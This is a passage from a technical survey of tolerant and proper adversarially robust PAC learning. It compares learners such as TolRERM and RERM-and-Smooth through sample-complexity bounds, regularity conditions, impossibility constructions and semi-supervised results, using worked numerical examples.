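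The figure of 240 also leaves out constants that are large in practice. With a million training examples and the values of the running example, the formula for T gives about 713 voters. If each voter needs 30 examples, the scheme stores about 21,400 examples. The compression bound from 2019 guarantees a robust error of at most 30% with 95% confidence. With ten million training examples, the same calculation gives a bound of 3.7%.

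The computation is even more demanding, by far. The finite selection has at least on the order of m²/β² points, which is more than 10^33 for a million examples, and every round of boosting calls RERM on V. TPaS calls an ordinary learner only once. In a 2025 paper, Ashtiani and colleagues described the earlier tolerant learners as either improper and complex or dependent on additional assumptions about H.

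### When no classifier is perfect on the reference sets

TPaS has no guarantee in the agnostic case because its proof uses Markov's inequality to bound the robust error by the ordinary error divided by β. In the running example, this multiplies the ordinary error by about 8 × 10^10. If even the best classifier in H is wrong on one perturbed example in a million, the resulting bound is far above 1 and therefore vacuous.

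The compression learner avoids this problem by setting some examples aside, as the 2019 learner did, but it judges the classifiers in H on V. If the best classifier in H fails on 50 of 1000 examples, the learner keeps the other 950, on which the problem is tolerantly realizable.

It then boosts on these examples using the robust loss on U. Each voter comes from the tolerant learner for the realizable case, run with ε = δ = 1/3, which needs on the order of v·d·ln(1 + 1/γ) examples, up to logarithmic factors. After a number of rounds proportional to log m, the majority vote correctly classifies every point in U(x) for each of the 950 examples x. Its robust training error on U is therefore at most 5%, which is the lowest robust training error on V of any classifier in H.

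Since the vote depends on relatively few examples, a compression bound carries this over to new data. The result is the full tolerant guarantee for every distribution. It takes on the order of

(v·d·ln(1 + 1/γ) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples, again up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the agnostic bound for transductive learners, this one does not multiply opt(V) by 2, and γ can be any positive number instead of 1.

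## 2022 to 2023: when a learner can stay inside the class

Both 2022 learners for small gaps can output functions outside H. So can the 2026 learner that needs no gap, which Montasser builds from about v* calls to RERM. Practitioners usually train one network and use it unchanged, which is closer to proper learning. Work from 2022 and 2023 therefore studied when a tolerant learner can call RERM once and output the result. For a small radius gap, the known conditions depend on the geometry of H. If the learner only has to withstand most perturbations, a finite VC dimension is enough.

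### Linear classifiers that no proper learner can learn

The 2019 class on which every proper learner fails consists of classifiers that differ only at isolated points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that, with contrived perturbation sets, every proper learner also fails on the class of linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin. The difficulty here comes from the perturbation sets. If they are balls of one radius, RERM learns linear classifiers from about d/ε² examples, a result the paper credits to Cullina and others.

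In the plane, let W = 1 and draw a circle of radius 1.02 around the origin. Every boundary line in the class crosses this circle, so every classifier labels some part of it 1. A line tangent to the circle of radius 1 cuts an arc of about 23 degrees off the larger one, and a classifier can label just this arc 1 and the rest of the larger circle 0.

Suppose six inputs all have label 0, and the larger circle is divided into 15 arcs of 24 degrees, one for each pair of inputs. The perturbation set of an input consists of the five arcs that belong to its pairs. Any classifier in the class assigns label 1 to some point on some arc, so it fails on both inputs of that arc's pair. For each pair, there is also a classifier that fails on those two inputs and is robust on the other four.

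Every classifier thus fails on at least a third of the inputs, as in the 2019 example. With 300 inputs, 100 training examples and one arc for each set of 100 inputs, the 2019 argument gives the same lower bound on the error of every proper learner. Circles with slightly different radii provide separate perturbation sets for all other sample sizes, so no finite number of examples is enough. As before, a vote of three classifiers with different arcs makes no errors.

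The version with 300 inputs divides the circle into about 4 × 10^81 arcs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that such sets are unlikely in practice. They leave open whether RERM works without a gap under joint conditions on the classifiers and the perturbation sets.

A gap between U and V makes this problem learnable only because it makes the guarantee trivial, at least if the arcs are assigned in random order. Any stretch of the circle of length 0.001 contains more than 10^77 arcs, and about a third of them belong to any given input. If V(x) contains all points within 0.001 of U(x), it therefore contains the whole circle for every input. Every classifier in the class then fails on every input, so opt(V) = 1 and any output satisfies the tolerant guarantee.

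### Regular classes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure the gap as an added distance, written g below, so g = γr for balls of radius r. They call a class H α-regular if, for every classifier h in H and every point x, there is a closed ball of radius α that contains x, possibly at its edge, and on which h always gives the label h(x). A class is regular if it is α-regular for some α > 0. They note that Awasthi, Frank and Mohri had used the same property in 2021 under the name pseudo-robustness.

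Halfspaces are α-regular for every α, because a ball containing a point near the boundary can extend away from the boundary. Classifiers that assign label 1 inside a disc of radius at least 1 and label 0 outside it form a 1-regular class.

A classifier that labels the points in a square 1 is not regular, because no disc inside the square contains a corner. A disc of radius α pushed into a corner stops about 0.41α short of it. The class of all intervals on the real line is not regular either, because it includes arbitrarily short intervals and no single α works for all of them. If every interval has length at least 2α, the class is α-regular.

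Smooth boundaries satisfy the condition if they do not bend too sharply or come too close to themselves. This is measured by the boundary's reach, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the boundary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a classifier whose boundary has reach α is α/2-regular. A square's boundary has reach zero because points on a diagonal have two nearest boundary points, even very close to a corner. Neural networks with piecewise linear units usually have boundaries with corners too, so this condition generally excludes them.

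### Training once on a slightly larger set

The algorithm of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, TolRERM, has two steps:

1. Choose a distance s at random between a and g, where a = εδg/7.
2. Run RERM on the training examples, using all points within s of U(x) as the perturbation set, and output the result.

The learner's output belongs to H. U(x) can have any shape as long as its diameter is at most some number D, and no classifier in H needs to be perfect.

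Let U_s(x) be the set of points within s of U(x). This set is usually infinite, so the robust loss class may be too rich for uniform convergence. The proof compares U_s(x) with a finite grid, built by covering U_s(x) with balls of radius a/2 and keeping the centres that lie in U_s(x).

Suppose h mislabels a point z within s − a of U(x). By regularity, some ball of radius a/2 contains z, and h is wrong on all of it. Every point in this ball is within a of z, so the ball lies in U_s(x). The centre of the ball is within a/2 of some grid point, which means that this grid point lies in the ball and h mislabels it too. For every classifier and every example, therefore,

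loss on U_(s−a) ≤ loss on the grid ≤ loss on U_s.

The grid has on the order of (D/a)^d points. By the counting argument for finite perturbation sets, the robust loss class on the grid has VC dimension of order v·d·log(D/a), up to a further logarithm. Uniform convergence therefore holds for the loss on the grid, which the algorithm never constructs.

Choosing the distance s at random handles the remaining difference between U_(s−a) and U_s. As s grows from 0 to g, the lowest training error in H can rise by at most 1 in total. With ε = δ = 0.05, this range contains 2800 steps of length a. Fewer than 60 of them can raise the error by more than ε/3, so a random s is unlikely to fall on one of them.

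The number of examples that suffices is of order

v·d·log(dD/(gεδ))/ε².

For balls, D/g = 2/γ, which is 20 in the running example. Without ε and δ, the factor is 10 × 10 × ln 200, or about 530, compared with 240 for the compression learner. Setting ε = δ = 0.05 inside the logarithm raises it to about 1130. TolRERM has the larger bound, but it makes only one call to RERM, and for a linear class it outputs a linear classifier.

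### A sandwich of three losses

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, isolated the general principle behind such proofs. Suppose three losses satisfy

ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ₂ ≤ ℓ₃

for every classifier and example, and uniform convergence holds for ℓ₂. A learner that minimizes the training error under ℓ₃ then has true error under ℓ₁ at most ε above the best true error under ℓ₃.

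Let ĥ be the output and h* the best classifier under ℓ₃. The true error of ĥ under ℓ₁ is at most its true error under ℓ₂, which, by uniform convergence, is at most its training error under ℓ₂ plus ε/2. That training error is at most its training error under ℓ₃, which is no larger than that of h*. The training error of h* under ℓ₃ is at most its true error under ℓ₃ plus ε/2. Because h* is fixed before the sample is drawn, about log(1/δ)/ε² examples are enough for this last step, however rich the loss class is.

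This lemma lets RERM run directly on V, without the random distance used in TolRERM. Let ℓ₁ be the loss on U, ℓ₂ the loss on a grid built from balls of radius g/2, and ℓ₃ the loss on V. In ten dimensions with γ = 0.1, covering a ball of radius 1.1r takes at most 45^10 balls of radius 0.05r. The factor in the running example therefore becomes 10 × ln(45^10), or about 380, and no longer depends on ε or δ. The coarser grid requires the class to be g/2-regular, whereas the proof for TolRERM uses balls of radius εδg/14.

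Raman and colleagues also state a version of regularity that measures distances between perturbations instead of points. They call a set of perturbations "nice" if, for every input and every classifier in H, each perturbation in the set belongs to a ball of perturbations, within the larger set, that all lead to the same label. RERM on the larger set then needs on the order of (v·log N)/ε² examples, where N is the number of balls of the same radius needed to cover the relevant perturbations.

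For example, suppose the adversary can rotate an image by up to 10 degrees and the reference set allows 12. Suppose also that whenever a classifier in H mislabels a rotation of at most 10 degrees, it mislabels every rotation in some 2-degree range that contains or borders that rotation and lies within the larger set. Checking twelve rotations, spaced 2 degrees apart, is then enough to find every error. With v = 10, the factor is 10 × ln 12, or about 25, regardless of the number of pixels. For halfspaces, Raman and colleagues verified their condition with balls of radius r and 3r, a gap of γ = 2.

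### Classes that are not regular

TolRERM also works for some classes with corners or thin regions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues replace the grid of points with a union of small balls that covers U_(s−a)(x) and stays inside U_s(x). The loss on this union lies between the losses on U_(s−a)(x) and U_s(x) for any class, regular or not. The drawback is that v in the bound becomes v_ball, the largest VC dimension of the robust loss class when the perturbation sets are balls of one radius.

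For example, TolRERM learns the class of all intervals on the line for any perturbation sets of bounded diameter, although the class isn't regular. It can do so because v_ball is at most 5. Whether an interval classifier is robust on an example with a ball of radius r depends on how the interval's left end compares with one number and its right end with another. For m examples, this allows at most (m+1)² patterns of success and failure. Since 7² = 49 is less than 2^6 = 64, the loss class cannot shatter six examples.

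For the 2019 class of VC dimension 1, v_ball is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Some condition on H is necessary, because Ashtiani and colleagues proved in 2025 that proper tolerant learning is impossible in general, even when the perturbation sets are balls.

### When the learner can only sample the perturbation sets

TolRERM needs an oracle that performs RERM on enlarged perturbation sets, while TPaS, the simple 2022 learner, needs only random points from V(x). Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that random points can be a poor substitute for the oracle when the shape of the perturbation sets is unknown, because a learner may need on the order of (D/g)^d of them.

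Their example has two inputs on a horizontal axis, the left one with label 0 and the right one with label 1. The class contains two linear classifiers with vertical boundaries. One boundary is at 0, between the inputs, and the other is so far to the right that its classifier labels both perturbation sets 0. The perturbation sets come in two versions:

| Perturbation set of each input | Robust error, boundary at 0 | Robust error, boundary far right |
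|---|---|---|
| A large ball on its own side | 0 | 1/2 |
| The same ball and a small one that reaches g/2 past 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The learner has to choose the first classifier in the first version and the second classifier in the second. Labelled examples don't help, because they are the same in both versions. Only a random point from a small ball reveals the second version. In ten dimensions, if the large ball has ten times the radius of the small one, at most one random point in 10^10 comes from the small ball.

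The proof restricts the learner to the two classifiers in H, so it establishes the bound only for proper learners. A linear classifier with its boundary at 0.6g would meet the tolerant guarantee in both versions without any queries. It is robust on both inputs in the first version and on only the left input in the second, where its error of 1/2 matches the benchmark.

### Being right on most perturbations

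Even with a gap between the two radii, the learner must still be right at every point of U(x). *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this requirement. It uses a distribution over the perturbations, such as the uniform one, and counts an example as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a share ρ of them. With ρ = 0 and a uniform distribution, the loss ignores mistakes only on sets of volume zero.

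They argue that a few rare perturbations cause much of the disadvantage of requiring worst-case robustness, and cite evidence that neural networks' adversarial examples lie in regions of small volume. On CIFAR-10, their training method beat every baseline they tested by six percentage points when the goal was robustness to 99% of the points in a maximum-norm ball around each input.

Robey and colleagues also claimed that this kind of learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Raman and colleagues proved that this is not true of proper learners in general. For every ρ below 1, they construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under this loss, even when the perturbation sets are balls and the distribution on them is uniform.

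The 2019 construction does not work here directly, because isolated points have no volume. Raman and colleagues therefore replace the private points of the 2019 classifiers with private regions of positive volume. They also reserve a region in the ball around each input that every classifier mislabels. If ρ = 0.1, this region has exactly 10% of the ball's volume, so each classifier is already at the limit and any further error in the ball counts as a failure. The shared regions do not raise the VC dimension, because all the classifiers label them alike.

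With 300 inputs, each private region takes up at most 4.4 × 10⁻⁹¹ of its ball. A classifier that mislabels exactly 10% of the ball has loss 0, but mislabeling even that much more raises its loss to 1.

### A gap in the share

Losses that change gradually avoid this difficulty. Let p be the share of perturbations that a classifier mislabels. Raman and colleagues show that if the loss is a function of p with slope at most L, a proper learner can succeed by minimizing the average training loss, using on the order of vL²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

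The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. For any fixed choice of one perturbation per training input, H can fit random labels on the m perturbed points only to order √(v·log(m/v)/m). The same bound holds for the share p, because p is an average over such choices, and a single classifier cannot fit random labels better on average than separate classifiers chosen for each set of perturbations. A loss with slope L multiplies the complexity by at most L.

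To apply this to the original loss, Raman and colleagues let the learner compete with classifiers that withstand a larger share of the perturbations. The learner must be right on a share 1−ρ, and the benchmark on a share 1−ρ*, with ρ* < ρ. The middle loss in the sandwich is then a ramp:

0 if p ≤ ρ*, (p − ρ*)/(ρ − ρ*) in between, and 1 if p ≥ ρ.

With ρ* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, a classifier that mislabels 7% of the perturbations has ramp loss 0.4. Its loss is 0 at the learner's limit and 1 at the benchmark's. The slope of the ramp is 1/(ρ − ρ*), so the learner that minimizes the training error at ρ* needs on the order of

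v/((ρ − ρ*)²·ε²)

examples, again up to logarithmic factors. In this example, v/(ρ − ρ*)² is 4000 for v = 10.

The case ρ* = 0 also gives a guarantee for RERM on U, with no gap in radius. The classifier it outputs is correct on a fraction 1−ρ of the perturbations for all but a fraction opt(U) + ε of the examples. This holds for any single distribution over the perturbations, which RERM does not need to know. With v = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million examples, ρ is about 3%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

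On the 2019 class with 300 inputs, RERM meets this guarantee perfectly under a uniform distribution because isolated points have no volume. But an adversary who knows their locations still succeeds on a quarter of the inputs on average.

### Radius and share compared

For proper learners, the two gaps lead to different conditions and bounds:

| | Gap in radius | Gap in share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner must be right on | All points within r | A share 1−ρ of U(x) |
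| Benchmark must be right on | All points within (1+γ)r | A share 1−ρ* of U(x) |
| Condition on H | Finite v and regularity | Finite v |
| Leading factor | v·d·log(1/γ) for small γ | v/(ρ − ρ*)² |

The bound for a gap in share does not contain the dimension. In 784 dimensions, its factor is still 4000 in the example with ρ* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, while the factor for regular classes with γ = 0.1 grows from 380 to about 29,800. But halving ρ − ρ* quadruples the first factor, while halving γ increases the second by only v·d·ln 2 (about 70 in the running example).

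But the protection is much weaker, especially in high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In ten dimensions, the points within 0.63r of x make up about 1% of the ball of radius r around x. A classifier can mislabel all of them, including x itself, and still count as robust at ρ = 0.01 under the uniform distribution. In 784 dimensions, it can mislabel every point within 0.994r of x.

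Linear classifiers cannot make errors of this shape, but they face a similar problem. In 784 dimensions, a halfspace labels 99% of the ball correctly once its boundary is about 0.083r away from x. An adversary who can choose the direction can then change the label by moving x about a twelfth of the permitted distance.

For a regular class, a sufficiently small share does rule out every error within r. If a g/2-regular classifier mislabels a point of U(x), it mislabels a ball of radius g/2 inside V(x). In the running example, this ball has 1/22¹⁰ of the volume of V(x), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A regular classifier that mislabels less than this share of V(x) is right on all of U(x). But with a share this small, the bound of order v/ρ² gives a factor of about 7 × 10²⁷. The grid argument gives a factor of 380 for the same guarantee, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of small balls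 instead of its square.

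## 2025: one robust training call followed by smoothing

TolRERM outputs a member of H but requires H to satisfy a condition such as regularity. The 2022 compression learner works for every class of finite VC dimension but combines hundreds of classifiers. At the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, Ashtiani and colleagues presented a learner that also needs only finite VC dimension. It calls RERM once and changes the resulting classifier only near its boundary. They also proved that any learner that works for all such classes must sometimes output a classifier outside H.

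### Train on the larger set, then vote

The learner, RERM-and-Smooth, has two steps:

1. Run RERM on the training examples with V as the perturbation set, to obtain a classifier h in H.
2. Label a new input z with the majority label that h gives to the points of W(z).

The vote is the same as in the 2022 perturb-and-smooth learner. That learner trains on random points, which can miss a small region that h mislabels. RERM accounts for all of V(x), so in the tolerantly realizable case it returns a classifier that makes no errors on the reference sets of the training inputs.

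The proof shows that the majority vote is right on U for most new inputs, even though h may still fail on V for many of them, as in the 2019 examples.

### Why the vote can be right when h is wrong

The proof places a finite set of points C(x), called an η-net, inside each V(x). If a classifier in H gives some label to at least a fraction η of V(x), it gives that label to at least one point of the net. For example, suppose V(x) is an interval on the line, η = 1/33, and the part that h mislabels is also an interval. Then 33 evenly spaced points are enough, because an interval covering 1/33 of V(x) cannot fit between two of them. In general, on the order of v/η points are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, because that many random points from V(x) form a net with positive probability.

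Let η be a third of the share of V(x) that W(z) occupies. For every classifier h in H and every example (x, y), three losses are then in order:

loss of the smoothed h on U ≤ loss of h on C ≤ loss of h on V.

The right-hand inequality holds because C(x) lies inside V(x). For the left-hand inequality, suppose the smoothed classifier mislabels some z in U(x). Then h mislabels at least half of W(z). Since W(z) lies inside V(x) and makes up a 3η fraction of V(x), h mislabels at least a 1.5η fraction of V(x). The net therefore contains a point h mislabels, so h has robust loss 1 on C.

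If each net has k points, the loss on C has a VC dimension of order v·log k by the counting argument for finite perturbation sets, so uniform convergence holds. In the tolerantly realizable case, h makes no robust training errors on V and therefore none on C. With enough examples, h has true robust error at most ε on C, and so the smoothed classifier has robust error at most ε on U.

The sandwich argument that Raman and colleagues used in 2022 involved three losses of a single classifier, and it needed a form of regularity to handle a gap between radii. Smoothing removes this condition because, for any hypothesis class, h mislabels at least half of a ball whenever the vote over that ball is wrong.

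If h is right on all of C(x), it mislabels less than a fraction η of V(x) and so, by the definition of η, less than a third of any W(z). With this margin, 83 random points from W(z) are usually enough to estimate the vote, as with perturb-and-smooth.

### How many examples it takes

In Euclidean space, W(z) has 1/(1+1/γ)^d of the volume of V(x), so 1/η = 3(1+1/γ)^d. With v/η points in each net, v·log k becomes v·(ln v + d·ln(1+1/γ)), up to constants. The number of examples that suffices in the tolerantly realizable case is therefore of order

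(v·(ln v + d·ln(1+1/γ)) + ln(1/δ))/ε,

again up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, the leading factor is 10 × (ln 10 + 10 × ln 11), or about 263. It was 240 for the compression learner and 2.6 × 10^11 for perturb-and-smooth. Because these figures leave out constants and logarithms, the difference between 240 and 263 has little meaning. The improvement over compression is in the algorithm, which calls RERM once instead of once in every round of boosting.

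Each net in the running example has on the order of 8 × 10^11 points. The nets appear only in the proof, so the learner never constructs one or needs the locations of its points. The sample bound depends on a net's size only through its logarithm.

A single call to RERM can be slow, as the hardness results for degree-2 polynomials show. Practitioners would have to replace RERM with adversarial training, and the theorem does not apply if adversarial training fails to find a classifier with zero robust training error.

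The bound still depends on d when γ = 1, where the factor in the running example is 92. This is because the net has to intersect every mislabelled region of V(x) that is as large as W(z), and V(x) has 2^d times the volume of W(z). Ashtiani and colleagues asked whether an inductive learner could avoid this dependence, since the bound for the 2021 transductive learner does not depend on d at γ = 1. They note that covering only U(x) would be enough, since U(x) and W(z) have the same volume at γ = 1. In 2026, Montasser removed the dependence on d for every γ.

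### When no classifier is perfect on V

In the tolerantly realizable case, a classifier with no training errors on V also has none on the nets C, so it minimizes both error counts. When every classifier makes errors, the one with the fewest on V may not have the fewest on C. Suppose that on 1000 training examples, classifier A makes 50 errors on V and 45 on C, while classifier B makes 60 on V and 30 on C. RERM on V picks A, but the standard theorem for the loss on C applies to the classifier with the fewest errors on C, which is B.

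For the agnostic case, Ashtiani and colleagues therefore run RERM on the nets instead of V and smooth the result as before. The output's error on U is at most opt(C) + ε, where opt(C) is the benchmark error on the nets. Since opt(C) ≤ opt(V), the tolerant guarantee follows. The number of examples grows from order 1/ε to order 1/ε², with the same leading factor. But the learner now needs the nets, which contain hundreds of billions of points per input in the running example.

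The guarantee holds without this change, although this proof needs it. The sandwich lemma of Raman and colleagues also covers the original algorithm, because the lemma requires uniform convergence only for the middle loss, which here is the loss on C. So RERM on V followed by smoothing also satisfies the tolerant guarantee in the agnostic case, with the same number of examples, and the learner doesn't need to know the nets.

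### A grid the learner can use

Ashtiani and colleagues also give a learner, RERM-and-Discretize, that uses an explicit set of points in both the realizable and the agnostic case. It starts from a grid that has a point within γr of every point of the space. C(x) now stands for the grid points in V(x).

1. Run RERM on the training examples with C as the perturbation set, to obtain a classifier h in H.
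2. Label a new input z with the label that h gives to the grid point nearest to z.

If the output mislabels some z in U(x), then h mislabels the grid point nearest to z. This point is within γr of z, and z is within r of x, so the grid point is within (1+γ)r of x and belongs to C(x). The output's loss on U is therefore at most the loss of h on C. The rest of the proof is as before, and the argument requires no volumes or majorities.

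The two points at −1 and +1 show why the last step matters. Let r = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, and let the grid be the multiples of 0.18. The reference balls have radius 0.99, so the grid points closest to 0 that RERM must classify correctly are −0.18 and 0.18. RERM may return the threshold at 0.17, and the adversary can then cause an error by moving +1 to 0.1. But after the nearest-neighbour step, the boundary lies halfway between the grid points 0 and 0.18, at 0.09. The adversary can move −1 only as far as −0.1 and +1 only as far as 0.1, so the new classifier has robust error zero on U.

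If each C(x) has at most k points, the number of examples is of order v·log k, divided by ε or ε². For a square grid, Ashtiani and colleagues bound this by

v·d·(ln(1+1/γ) + ln d),

or 470 in the running example. They describe the bound as slightly better than the one for smoothing because it has no ln v, but it gains a term with ln d. For 784-pixel images, it gives about 71,000, compared with 18,800 for smoothing.

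Much of this increase comes from a loose upper bound on the number of grid points. Comparing volumes shows that a Euclidean ball of radius 1.1r in ten dimensions contains at most about 1.5 × 10^13 of them, which lowers the factor from 470 to 304. The learner can round a new input's coordinates to find the nearest grid point, but training is still impractical at this size if RERM has to go through the grid points one by one.

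### Why the learner has to leave the class

For any dimension d, radius r and upper bound g, Ashtiani and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn tolerantly for any tolerance γ between 0 and g. They adapt the 2019 construction, in which classifiers differ only at private points near the inputs.

Take n inputs on a line, more than 2(1+g)r apart so that their reference balls do not overlap. Each subset Z of the inputs gets its own prime number p and its own classifier h_Z. Next to every input x in Z, this classifier labels the points

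x + r/p, x + r/p², x + r/p³, …

1, and it labels everything else 0. With r = 1, these points are at distances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on from x when p = 2, and at 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on when p = 3. Powers of different primes are never equal, so at most one classifier labels any given point 1, and the class cannot shatter two points.

Suppose the true label of every input is 0. Every ball around an input in Z, however small, contains points that h_Z mislabels. Around the other inputs, h_Z makes no mistakes within the reference ball. Its robust loss is therefore the same on U as on V, and opt(U) = opt(V), so the gap makes the benchmark no easier to reach. A much smaller adversary would not help either, because every classifier in the class would have the same robust errors even if the adversary could move inputs by only a thousandth of the reference radius.

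The rest follows the 2019 argument. The class keeps only the classifiers that fail on exactly half of the inputs, and the distribution is uniform over the half on which one of them does not fail. That classifier has robust error zero on V, but a proper learner that has seen at most a quarter of the inputs cannot identify it, and the learner's expected error is at least 1/3 for some choice of the distribution. Combining copies of this construction for all sample sizes gives a single class on which every proper learner fails. In higher dimensions, the construction is placed on a line in the larger space, and the classifiers label every point off the line 0.

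RERM-and-Smooth succeeds on this class. The points labelled 1 have zero volume, so the majority label in every W(z) is 0 and the output classifier labels everything 0. This classifier is correct everywhere, although it isn't in the class.

The impossibility result does not apply to regular classes, for which Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave a proper learner, because their classifiers cannot single out an isolated point. Proper learning would still fail if the points were replaced with intervals, which have volume, as long as the intervals were too short to touch one another. These intervals would have to shrink towards the inputs, so the class would not be α-regular for any α.

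### What "almost proper" guarantees

Smoothing can change the label of a point z only if h gives both labels within W(z). For balls, the smoothed classifier therefore agrees with h everywhere except within γr of h's decision boundary. If h is robust on V for an input x, the smoothed classifier agrees with h on all of U(x).

How much the boundary moves depends on its shape. A halfspace doesn't change at all, because a ball centred on one side of a flat boundary has more than half its volume on that side. RERM-and-Smooth is therefore a proper learner for halfspaces. With a smoothing radius of 0.1 in the plane, a disc of radius 1 shrinks to a radius of about 0.998. A square's corners become rounded and move inwards by about half the smoothing radius. Thin regions can vanish. On the line, smoothing removes any interval shorter than γr, because the interval never makes up a majority of W(z).

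"Almost proper" therefore describes where the boundary lies, and the output can differ from h in other important ways. In the impossibility example, smoothing changes labels only at isolated points but reduces the robust error from an average of at least 1/3 to 0. The output may also lack the form that made H attractive. A smoothed neural network generally doesn't have the original architecture, and estimating one majority with 83 random points takes 83 evaluations of the original network. RERM-and-Discretize needs only one evaluation per input, but its boundary follows the faces of the grid cells.

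The training step resembles experiments that train with a larger radius. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two adversarial training methods, ReBAT and the new RPAT++, on the CIFAR-10 images, with and without a stronger training adversary. The stronger adversary's radius rises to 10/255 in the maximum norm after the first reduction of the learning rate. Such comparisons usually use 8/255, so the increase would correspond to γ = 0.25. At the best checkpoints, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 82.1% to 77.6% for ReBAT and from 82.6% to 79.3% for RPAT++. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, rose by only 0.19 and 0.25 percentage points, to about 51% for both. The experiment doesn't test RERM-and-Smooth, because neither method takes a vote over W.

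### Saving labels with unlabelled inputs

Labels are often much harder to get than inputs. A hospital may have many images but few that a doctor has labelled. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, showed that a robust learner judged under the same perturbations as the best classifier can learn from few labels if it has enough unlabelled inputs.

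The number of labels depends on a dimension v_U, which is at most v. v_U is the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way while keeping the label constant across each input's perturbation set. For halfspaces through the origin, with inputs in the unit ball and perturbations of size 0.25, v_U is about 1/0.25² = 16, even if the inputs have 784 coordinates.

The saving can be large, as in the columns of three points that Blum and colleagues used against boosting. Suppose there are n columns, and the adversary can also move a middle point to either end. Every classifier labels the top points 1 and the bottom points 0. No classifier is constant on the perturbation set of a middle point, and the only robust label for a top point is 1, so v_U = 0. The end of each column that occurs in the data determines the label of the middle point, so the learner only has to find out which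 end that is, and unlabelled inputs are enough for this. A learner that receives only labelled examples would need on the order of n/ε of them.

The method of Attias and colleagues first learns a classifier h₁ with low ordinary error from the labelled examples. It treats each classifier in H as undefined on inputs where that classifier is not robust, which lowers the relevant dimension from v to v_U. It then uses h₁ to label the unlabelled inputs and runs an agnostic robust learner on them.

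Suppose the goal is a robust error of 3% and opt(U) = 0. If h₁ has an ordinary error of 1%, whether or not it is robust, the perfect classifier in H has a robust error of at most 1% on the newly labelled data. The robust learner can therefore reach 2% on these data. The new labels differ from the true ones on at most 1% of inputs, so the learner's robust error on the true labels is at most 3%.

The labelled sample is of order v_U/ε and the unlabelled sample is of order v·v*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The unlabelled bound contains v* only because it relies on the 2019 robust learner. Any agnostic robust learner would work instead, including Hanneke and Shaeiri's 2026 learner, whose bound is linear in v without a gap.

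With tolerance, RERM-and-Discretize can take over the second part, but learning the partly undefined classifiers still requires a complicated algorithm. Ashtiani and colleagues avoid it by using the unlabelled inputs to reduce H to a finite list of candidates:

1. For every possible labelling of the n unlabelled inputs, run RERM on V. Keep the resulting classifier if it makes no robust errors on that labelling.
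2. Run RERM on the labelled examples, choosing only among the candidates and using the grid points C as the perturbation set.
3. Apply the nearest-neighbour step to the result.

If opt(V) = 0, one of the labellings in step 1 is the true one. The classifier that RERM finds for it has low robust error on C, so the list contains a good candidate. By Sauer's lemma, the list has at most on the order of n^(v_V) members, where v_V is defined like v_U but for the sets V(x). Choosing among N candidates takes about (ln N)/ε or (ln N)/ε² labels, so the leading factor in the number of labels is v_V·ln n.

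With v_V = 3 and n = 10,000, the list has at most about 7 × 10^11 candidates, a number whose logarithm is about 27. In the running example, the bound for RERM-and-Discretize with labelled data alone has a leading factor of 470. However, as written, step 1 calls RERM 2^10,000 times. The learner could extend the labellings one input at a time and drop each one as soon as no classifier fits it robustly. This would lower the maximum to about 1.5 × 10^16 calls, which is still far too many.

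### The factor of 3 without a perfect classifier

The semi-supervised guarantees are weaker in the agnostic case. Suppose opt(U) = 5%. In the method of Attias and colleagues, h₁ can then have an ordinary error of 5%, so the best robust classifier can fail on 10% of the newly labelled data. Going back to the true labels adds another 5%, bringing the total to 15%, or 3·opt(U), plus ε.

Attias and colleagues proved that a learner with only on the order of v_U labels cannot guarantee a factor below 3/2 for every class, even with unlimited unlabelled data. To reduce the factor to 1, the learner needs a number of labels proportional to the robust shattering dimension, which can be much larger than v_U. They left open the best possible factor between 3/2 and 3.

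The tolerant learner has the same factor for a different reason. When no classifier is perfect, step 1 can no longer discard labellings that no classifier fits, and the list grows to order n^v. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore prune the list. If two candidates agree on every unlabelled input where both are robust on C, the learner keeps only the one that is robust on more of the unlabelled inputs.

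Pruning may remove the best candidate. Suppose that candidate fails on 5% of examples and is non-robust on at most 5% of the unlabelled inputs. Its replacement is at least as robust, and the two can differ only where at least one of them is non-robust, which is at most 10% of inputs. The replacement therefore fails on at most 15% of examples, apart from sampling terms.

| | No gap (2022) | With a gap (2025) |
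|---|---|---|
| Realizable case assumes | opt(U) = 0 | opt(V) = 0 |
| Leading factor for labels, realizable case | v_U | v_V·ln n |
| Leading factor for unlabelled inputs | v·v* | v·d·(ln(1+1/γ) + ln d) |
| Unlabelled factor in the running example, at most | 20,470 | 470 |
| Agnostic guarantee | 3·opt(U) + ε | 3·opt(V) + ε |
| Output | Any function | Member of H, discretized |

The factor of 3 weakens the tolerant guarantee further. For the two points at −1 and +1 with r = 0.95 and γ = 0.1, opt(U) is 0 and opt(V) is 1/2. The guarantee without a gap bounds the error by ε, while the tolerant one allows 3/2, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1.

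Unlabelled data do not make proper learning possible in general. Attias and colleagues show that the 2019 counterexample still holds with any finite number of unlabelled inputs, because the learner never sees all the inputs that can occur. If the learner knows exactly which inputs can occur, proper learning is possible in the realizable case. The learner can discard every classifier whose prediction changes within any of those inputs' perturbation sets, then run ordinary training on the rest.

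### Tolerance and smoothed analysis

In an appendix, Ashtiani and colleagues compare tolerance with smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain why the simplex algorithm is usually fast even though it is slow in the worst case. Smoothed analysis lets an adversary choose an input and then adds a little random noise to it.

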